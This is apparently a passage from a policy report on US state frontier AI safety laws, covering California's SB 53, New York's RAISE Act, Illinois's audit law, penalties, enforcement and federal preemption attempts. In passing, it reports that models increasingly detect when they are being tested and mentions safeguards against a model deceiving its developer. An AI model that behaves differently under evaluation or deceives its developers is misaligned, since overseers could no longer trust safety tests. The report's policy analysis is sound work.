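The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also addressed Newsom's demand for evidence. It argued that sound policy can rely on modelling, adversarial testing and comparison with other industries, as well as on harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict the damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Because the evidence on AI was incomplete and experts disagreed about it, the report favoured laws that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting requirements. That gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill before the evidence was complete.

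The evidence had also grown since the veto. Bommasani and colleagues cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. They noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models had also become better at detecting tests, which could make dangerous systems look safe. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own documents, so it was only as reliable as their testing and candour. A transparency index had scored developers an average of 47% for disclosing information about risks and 31% for disclosing what they were doing to reduce them.

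On thresholds, the group partly agreed with Newsom. It found training computation a poor guide to risk, partly because developers increasingly spend computation on running models as well as training them, and thought training computation should serve at most as a first filter. But the alternatives closer to Newsom's idea of actual risk also had problems, because nobody had agreed on which risk tests to trust and a company learns a model's effect on society only after releasing it. The group advised choosing a threshold that fits the aim of the law and keeping a way to replace it.

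### How Wiener rebuilt the bill

Wiener began 2025 with a much smaller proposal. The first version of SB 53 contained whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Both came from SB 1047 and had attracted less opposition than the rest of that bill. After the Working Group released its report, he added requirements to publish safety rules and report incidents.

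Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presented SB 53 as enacting the group's recommendations. The law does so on disclosure and in its narrow definition of reportable incidents, which Bommasani and colleagues advised so that serious reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It also accepts reports from the public and gives whistleblowers some protection for dangers that break no law, as the group recommended.

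SB 53 does much less about verification. Bommasani and colleagues called independent assessment essential and wanted a safe harbour for researchers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action for testing a company's model without permission. SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and it contains no safe harbour. The group also suggested letting agencies widen the list of reportable incidents as they learned more, but California's emergency office has no power to do so.

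SB 53's revenue test only partly follows the report's advice. The group cautioned against judging AI developers by ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. It accepted such a test where the aim is to protect start-ups. SB 53 filters first by computation, as the group proposed, but its second filter, revenue, measures the size of the company rather than the danger of the model.

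To get this far, Wiener had given up the duty of reasonable care, the bar on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, yearly audits, the board, and the checks on customers of large computing providers. He kept some form of published safety rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and CalCompute.

SB 53 ended up close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024, except that it left out shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had called that liability the core of its plan because it would make companies write good safety rules when no regulator checked them. Wiener's office stressed that the law imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Companies therefore decide what their rules contain, as Anthropic wanted, but they don't face the penalty for bad rules that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

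Companies remained divided over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, which fought it, had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they already followed comparable federal or European ones. Meta, a member of the AI Alliance that had opposed SB 1047, called the signed law a positive step. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz continued to object to rules on how companies develop AI. Wiener's office collected endorsements from the founders of several start-ups, whom opponents of SB 1047 had claimed to be defending. It also quoted Stuart Russell's complaint that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

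Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, compared with 29 to 9 for SB 1047, so dropping the most disputed duties had won Wiener no additional yes votes in that chamber. The governor's decision did change, and Newsom would have found it awkward to reject a bill that cited a report he had commissioned and a critic of SB 1047 had led.

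Wiener was also lucky with the timing. On 1 July 2025, two weeks after the report came out, the US Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from the federal budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, SB 53's new duties might have been unenforceable from the start.

### The bargaining over the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the California group reported. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, both well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, then waited six months for Hochul's decision.

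Technology companies used the time to lobby, spending millions of dollars according to a statement from the sponsors published by the New York State Senate. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the final changes to the conflict between that pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

Hochul's opening offer was to replace the entire bill with a text almost identical to SB 53. Route Fifty reports that the talks at first seemed to have reached a stalemate. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she explained that the bill would have placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the term "unreasonable risk", which the bill never defined, but a less fair reason to adopt California's text, which avoids the difficulty by not requiring any particular level of safety.

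The sponsors accepted her draft as the base but secured the 72-hour reporting deadline, the stricter wording on safety frameworks and the new AI office. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on computing spending. Route Fifty points out that this test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower.

Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators adopt these changes, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One provision of her memorandum lets a developer describe the limits of what it knows in an incident report if an outsider has modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This helps companies that release their model weights, because they often cannot see what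 others have done with them.

Legislators quickly carried out their side of the agreement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they introduced the amending bill in the Assembly the day before the 2026 session opened. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the amendments considerably watered down the bill the legislature had passed. Bores compared the deal with California's law instead, and said the sponsors had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both views were right, because the amendments removed the part of the RAISE Act that could have stopped a release, but New York's reporting duties and rulemaking powers still go beyond California's.

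The lopsided June votes gave the sponsors less leverage than they might have expected. The margins were large enough to override a veto, but New York's Democratic legislators had not overridden Hochul before, and she could negotiate as if they never would. SB 53 strengthened her position further. From September 2025, a governor who wanted a weaker bill no longer had to explain what should replace it, because she could offer a law that another Democratic governor had just signed and that the main companies were already preparing to follow.

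Yet the same California law made a complete veto harder to defend, since the largest developers would have to do most of the work to comply with it anyway. Hochul presented the similarity as an advantage, saying in a statement quoted by eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) that the act built on California's framework and created "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states".

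President Trump may also have helped the bill. On 11 December he signed an executive order meant to discourage state AI laws, directing federal lawyers to challenge them. When Hochul signed the act eight days later, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She faced an election in 2026, and a public disagreement with Trump would not hurt a Democrat in New York.

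### Illinois, Utah and Connecticut

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed Illinois and New York as states considering whether to require published safety protocols and yearly outside audits. A year later, Illinois became the only state to enact the audit requirement. Its SB 315 otherwise uses much of the language that California and New York had adopted, so the largest developers had already prepared for most of its requirements. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, 38 days after it passed both houses, whereas Hochul took 190 days to sign the RAISE Act.

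Illinois had an advantage that the two earlier states lacked. In 2024, Wiener had to defend a kind of law that no American state had tried, against predictions that companies would leave. By the spring of 2026, SB 53 had been in force for several months, so opponents could no longer call its basic duties an experiment. Adding one new requirement was therefore easier than proposing everything at once would have been.

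The approach failed in Utah, where Republicans hold both chambers and the governor's office. The White House opposed a transparency bill for frontier developers, and the bill was withdrawn in 2026. One-party control of the state government had helped in California and New York, but it was not enough when the party's own president opposed the bill. Utah's legislators had less reason than Hochul to defy him.

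Only California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Democrats hold both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, although Republicans also sponsored Illinois's SB 315. Connecticut's legislators took up AI in SB 5, but the state does not have this requirement.

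## Enforcing the laws: audits, penalties and the first year

California, New York and Illinois leave it to their attorneys general to sue developers that break their frontier AI laws. Detecting violations is harder. The states rely mostly on what companies publish and report, and Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028. Members of the public cannot sue under any of the three laws, except that California employees can sue if their company punishes them for whistleblowing. The public can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence.

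### What an attorney general can do

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four violations that carry financial penalties: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's own compliance, not reporting an incident, and not following the company's own framework. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report critical safety incidents, but a company with $400 million in revenue that kept one secret would owe nothing under this clause. The Attorney General might still pursue it under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. New York seems to have the same gap, since the National Law Review describes its main penalties as applying to failures by large developers.

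SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General more enforcement powers than SB 53 does. Under the text the Legislature approved, he could have asked a court to stop a violation and award damages, and he could have read the unredacted versions of a company's safety protocol and audit report. Courts could have disregarded a corporate structure designed to avoid liability. SB 53 has none of these provisions. It requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years but gives the Attorney General no express right to see them, so he would have to use his general powers to demand documents in an investigation.

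SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. It stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so San Francisco, for example, could not pass a stricter ordinance.

### Audits in SB 1047, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

An attorney general who suspects a violation needs evidence, and most of it is inside the company. To address this, SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, listed any violations and assessed whether the staff in charge of compliance had enough authority to do the job. The company would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

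Auditors could also have been fined up to $10 million for a series of related violations. That clause was carelessly drafted. It applies to auditors who violate a particular paragraph, but that paragraph covers the developer's duty to publish the report. The ban on misrepresentations by auditors is in the next paragraph.

According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a draft of SB 53 required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement before the bill passed. The law instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, so a company that hardly uses them could presumably comply by saying so.

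Illinois revived the audit requirement, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require an independent third party to audit developers' compliance. The duty applies to large frontier developers and starts a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The developer has to hire the auditor, so this rule cannot prohibit a fee for the audit.

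| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Draft of SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year of audits | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| What the auditor checks against | The bill's own duties, including reasonable care | The company's safety protocol | The company's frontier AI framework |
| What counts as a failure | Any violation | "Substantial noncompliance" | Breaking the framework |
| What the public sees | A redacted report | Nothing required | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
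| What the state gets | The redacted report, and the full one on request | A high-level summary | The summary and redacted report |

### Auditing a company against its own rules

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but the auditor compares the company's conduct with promises the company wrote itself. Under SB 1047, by contrast, an auditor could have reported that a company followed its own protocol and still failed to take reasonable care.

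How much that is worth depends on the wording of the promises. These three are invented, but a company could put any of them in a framework:

| Commitment | What an auditor could establish |
|---|---|
| "Before each release, outside biologists will test the model. We will not release it if novices using it complete more than 20% of the test tasks." | Whether the test took place, who ran it, the score, and whether the company released the model anyway |
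| "Senior managers will consider test results before each release." | Whether a meeting took place and whether the results were in the papers for it |
| "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | Very little, unless the company has written down somewhere what it considers appropriate |

An auditor can check compliance with the first commitment, because test logs have dates and the company's release records show whether a model went out before or after the result. An auditor can also check who had access to the model's weights, whether the company published changes to its framework on time, and whether the safeguards in the transparency report were switched on. An engineer or a good accountant could do many of these routine checks. But the framework gives the auditor no basis for saying that 20% should have been 5%, or that the biologists used the wrong tasks.

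Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require protocols that an outsider could check, and a yearly audit gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

Still, a company that knows an auditor is coming is less likely to skip a test it has promised, and anyone can read a published framework and see whether it commits the company to anything. A law could also require auditors to list the commitments that were too vague to check, without requiring the auditor or the state to decide what level of safety is right, which nobody agrees on.

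### California's auditing laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires any developer to have an audit.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verification organisation may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must have a procedure for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or lose their independence.

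SB 813 as signed offers companies much less in return for volunteering for an audit than the version that Bengio, Russell and 19 others supported in April 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that, under early drafts, a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an accredited body had certified its model, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. A later draft replaced the Attorney General's role in accreditation with a new state AI commission. Both provisions were dropped before the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to 0. Under the signed law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Critics of the original version had reason to be pleased with that change.

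AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who helped run the audited system at the company in the past 12 months.

The auditor must report whether the company followed the internal safety rules within the audit's scope, and must disclose anything the auditor could not examine. This disclosure matters because a clean report is worth little if the auditor never saw the test logs, and readers might otherwise never find out.

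But the auditor has to give the report only to the company. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the law will help the public mainly when another law, such as Illinois's, requires the company to publish the results.

The rules on auditor independence are also weaker than in an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars it only during the audit. Enforcement also depends on complaints. The agency may investigate once somebody reports an auditor, and it can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. In financial auditing, by contrast, a body that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, routinely inspects audit firms.

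Illinois's audits start in 2028, a year before California's registry, so the first round probably won't be subject to California's independence rules. After that, an auditor who checks a company's framework for Illinois may also need to register in California, because SB 53 requires the company to follow the same framework, but the statute leaves this unclear.

There is also no agreed way yet to audit a frontier developer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that such standards may not exist. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards future audit requirements, and predicted that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". But mandatory audits of frontier developers will start in 2028 at the earliest,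 unless Congress or another state moves faster.

### Penalties

California and New York, the two states that rewrote their bills, also cut the fines. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a late analysis by the California Legislature. In New York, the RAISE Act as passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois has the same limits.

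SB 1047 would instead have capped the penalty at 10% of the market cost of the computation used to train the model, and at 30% for a repeat violation. The earlier example of a training run on 50,000 chips costs $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the maximum would have been $21.6 million for a first violation and $64.8 million for a repeat.

| | SB 1047 (example run) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
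|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation, at most | $21.6 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Later violations, at most | $64.8 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| First penalty as a share of $500 million revenue | 4.3% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| First penalty as a share of $50 billion revenue | 0.04% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.002% |

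For somebody earning $70,000 a year, 0.2% is $140. The same person's share at the $50 billion company's rate is $1.40.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what it would gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a promised safety test would delay a launch by a month, and the delay would cost the company 1% of that month's revenue. The $500 million company would lose about $417,000, less than a guaranteed fine of $1 million for skipping the test. The $50 billion company would lose about $42 million, so it would save some $41 million by skipping the test and paying the fine. If the state catches only one violation in four, the expected fine drops to $250,000, and even the smaller company would gain by skipping the test.

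Developers have reasons to comply besides the fine. A state lawsuit is bad publicity, customers and government buyers may ask about it, and an injured person could cite the violation in a negligence case. Executives may also want to obey the law. But the fine itself barely deters the largest developers, which train the models that worry legislators most.

SB 1047's fines were less severe than their percentages suggest. The Attorney General could have collected them only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped a test without causing such harm or threat would have faced a court order but not a percentage-based fine. SB 53 allows a fine for breaking a safety commitment even if no harm results. Because SB 1047 tied its maximum fine to the price of computing, the maximum for an identical training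 run would have halved if the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1.

Lawmakers can make a penalty grow with the company by setting it as a percentage of revenue, as the European Union does. Its AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A fine that large would be absurd for a late document, but SB 53 already requires courts to base the amount on the severity of the violation.

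Defining a violation would also help. SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but doesn't specify whether a company that breaks its framework for 60 days has committed one violation or 60. One skipped test could count as two violations if the company also claimed to have run it. The count matters even more in New York and Illinois, where a second violation costs up to three times as much as the first.

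### California's first year

Most of the information California receives under SB 53 is confidential, and the first official summaries are not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't check whether a company has filed what the law requires.

The frameworks and transparency reports are public. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53, before the law required it to. It is not always clear which companies must publish one, because the law's definitions depend on how much computation a company uses, and companies seldom disclose that.

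In late 2025, shortly before the law took effect, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of the companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or said when they would pause development. SaferAI favours strict standards and chose its own criteria, so the percentages are open to argument, and a low score does not violate the law.

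The best-known allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company was treating as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that risk level against misaligned behaviour, such as a model deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant to apply only to models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

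OpenAI may well be right about what it meant, but the company accused of breaking the rule also wrote it and is the best witness to its meaning. A judge can read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but courts tend to be more lenient when the result is a fine. Legislators could avoid the dispute by specifying that a framework means what a reasonable outside reader would understand it to mean on the day of the release.

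Attorney General Bonta's decision to sue OpenAI under older laws in November makes sense. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and the older laws also let him ask a judge to order changes at the company.

### New York prepares

New York has set up a larger enforcement system than California, but did so late. The office that runs the RAISE Act, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring cases under the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit and was still hiring its staff.

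DIGIT handles registration and incident reports, and James's unit sues. After a hearing, DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures or false information. A company that filed a year late would owe $365,000. The Paypers (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. It reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that did not.

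DIGIT's guidance, as the National Law Review describes it, requires companies to submit summaries of risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, which would make the first due on 30 April 2027. Companies must also renew their disclosure statements every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership or other important details change.

The research centre at Binghamton University could matter more than the fines. It has $55 million in donations and capital and will run its own evaluations of advanced AI systems. State reviewers who have tested a model are better placed to notice when a company makes a misleading statement about it, which is a violation James can take to court.

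### How to judge compliance from outside

A reader without access to a company's files can still check several things.

| What to check | Where to look | Available |
|---|---|---|
| The framework covers all ten subjects that SB 53 lists | The company's website | Since January 2026 |
| A report on the new model appeared no later than the release | The model card or system card | At each release |
| Every test the framework promises has a result or an explained redaction | The framework and the system card, side by side | At each release |
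| The company justified any material change within 30 days | The current framework and an older saved copy | After each change |
| How many incidents and employee complaints the state has reviewed | California's yearly summaries | From 2027 |
| Whether an auditor found violations | Audit summaries under Illinois law | From 2028 |

The third check is the most productive, but it needs a copy of the framework saved on the day of the release, because the company may have changed the text by the time anyone complains. A missing result gives a complainant something specific to ask the company about, and to report to the Attorney General if the company has no answer. It does not prove a violation, since the company may have run the test and reported it badly, which would be a lesser failure.

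Readers will need more caution with the state summaries. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that a report of zero incidents for 2026 could mean either a quiet year or one with serious failures that injured nobody.

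## Federal attempts to block state AI laws without replacing them

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried to block state AI laws in general. They first proposed a moratorium, which would have banned enforcement of such laws for a set number of years. When Congress would not pass one, they turned to an executive order, the courts and a federal regulator. None of these measures would have replaced the state safety duties with federal ones, and by the end of November 2026 none had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

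### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The text, as quoted by DLA Piper, would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) reports that Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, was instrumental in drafting the moratorium. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A late change exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, but the exemption would not have covered a law like SB 53, whose penalties are civil.

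A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions that are not mainly about the budget. To satisfy that rule, House Republicans seemed ready to argue that conflicting state laws would make it harder for the Commerce Department to buy modern AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* predicted that critics would find this argument contrived.

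Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that states regulating AI models could lose their share of $500 million in new funding under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays to extend internet access. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted the condition after the committee specified that it did not apply to all of the $42 billion already set aside for BEAD. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new wording still held the $42 billion hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

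The House text would have barred California from enforcing SB 53 until 2035. Cruz's text would have let the state enforce the law if it gave up the federal money. An even split of the $500 million would have given each state $10 million, which California might well have given up to enforce SB 53. If Cantwell was right that $42 billion was at stake, that choice would have been much harder.

State officials of both parties objected to the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* counts 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. According to Axios' *Senate strikes AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI rules and disliked putting internet grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to stop AI tools copying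 singers' voices without consent.

Over the last weekend in June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. It exempted "generally applicable" laws, including those on child safety and on a person's voice or likeness, as long as they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this phrase would cause lawsuits and might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. SB 53 would probably not have qualified for the exemption, because its safety duties apply only to AI developers.

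Blackburn abandoned the deal on the Monday night and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. In the Associated Press article *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* (2025), Blackburn says states had protected children and entertainers while Congress had failed to legislate.

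The moratorium had more support than the final vote suggests. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, which opposed the ban, agreed that just hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The budget bill itself passed by 51 votes to 50, so Republican leaders could not risk losing many of their own members over a side issue. Cruz himself voted to strike his provision after the deal collapsed.

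### The defence bill

Republican leaders soon looked for another bill to carry preemption. On 17 November 2025, reports emerged that House leaders were considering the annual defence authorisation bill, and Trump backed preemption on social media the next day, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the idea.

Defence bills do not have to satisfy the Byrd rule, so this one could have carried an outright ban instead of a funding condition. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, and a ban with no federal rules attached offered Democrats little. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed both this attempt and a draft executive order (Matsui 2025). A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general also opposed a federal ban (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State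 Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). House leaders dropped the plan in early December, and Congress passed the defence bill without it.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December, and it closely followed the draft Matsui had described. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress passed one. White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the steps:

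- The Attorney General had 30 days to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be challenging state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose BEAD money other than the funds for building networks.
- Other agencies were to consider denying discretionary grants to states with conflicting laws unless those states signed a binding promise not to enforce them.
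- After the Commerce list came out, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

The order also asked White House officials to draft legislation for Congress, but barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. It did not place the same limit on the task force, though the White House promised not to target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children, according to the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

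#### What an order can do to a state law

An executive order instructs the president's own officials. It does not repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one, so a developer that stopped publishing its safety framework because of Trump's order would still be breaking SB 53. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can make federal law that displaces a state law. Courts decide whether a federal law does so, and can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

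| Tool | Who uses it | Effect on a state law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in a federal statute | Congress | States cannot enforce it | The House moratorium, never enacted |
| Funding condition in a statute | Congress | It stands, but the state may lose money | Cruz's version, never enacted |
| Executive order | President | None directly | Order 14365 |
| Binding regulation | An agency with authority over the subject | Overrides conflicting state law if courts uphold it | The standard the FCC was told to consider |
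| Policy statement | An agency | None directly, though a company can cite it in court | The FTC's proposal of July 2026 |
| Lawsuit | A company or the Justice Department | A judge can block all or part of it | The challenge to Colorado's law |

The funding conditions are the order's most direct threat, but they are legally vulnerable. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but said such conditions should be clear and related to the programme's purpose. The order's conditions come from the president, five months after the Senate removed a similar one, so a state could argue that Congress never authorised them. The order partly addresses this problem by applying the BEAD condition only as far as federal law allows.

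State legislators kept pursuing AI bills despite the threats. In June 2026 the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld any money. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's SB 315, dismissed the order, saying "we're pretty independent".

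Pressure inside the Republican party worked better, at least for a while. Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew Utah's transparency bill after the White House opposed it, but he told a panel in Washington on 1 December that he would bring it back in the coming session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

#### The task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force on 9 January 2026 in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). In October, her successor, Todd Blanche, merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

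*The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists six tasks for the new group, most of which concern criminal enforcement, coordination and misuse of AI. The group also coordinates the Justice Department's civil lawsuits, so it can still challenge state laws, but challenging them is no longer its only job.

### The Colorado lawsuits

Trump's order names only one state law, Colorado's SB24-205, which was enacted in 2024 and became the first target in court. It was an anti-discrimination law rather than a frontier safety law, and required reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring, lending and student admissions.

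Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on the equal protection argument alone. It objected that the act required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

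The court let the Justice Department join the lawsuit, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). In *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had shown no sign of going to court against a state AI law, but that is accurate only for cases the government started itself.

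Colorado changed the law before any judge had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

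The suits may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado officials had wanted to change the law for some time. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original, and legislators had already postponed it because they could not agree on amendments. The state's retreat is therefore weak evidence that federal pressure works on a state whose officials support their law.

### Lawsuits against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

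Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of late November 2026. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), an overview of New York's preparations to enforce the RAISE Act, mentions no challenge to it. Large developers have little reason to sue, since they already publish safety frameworks and the fines are small.

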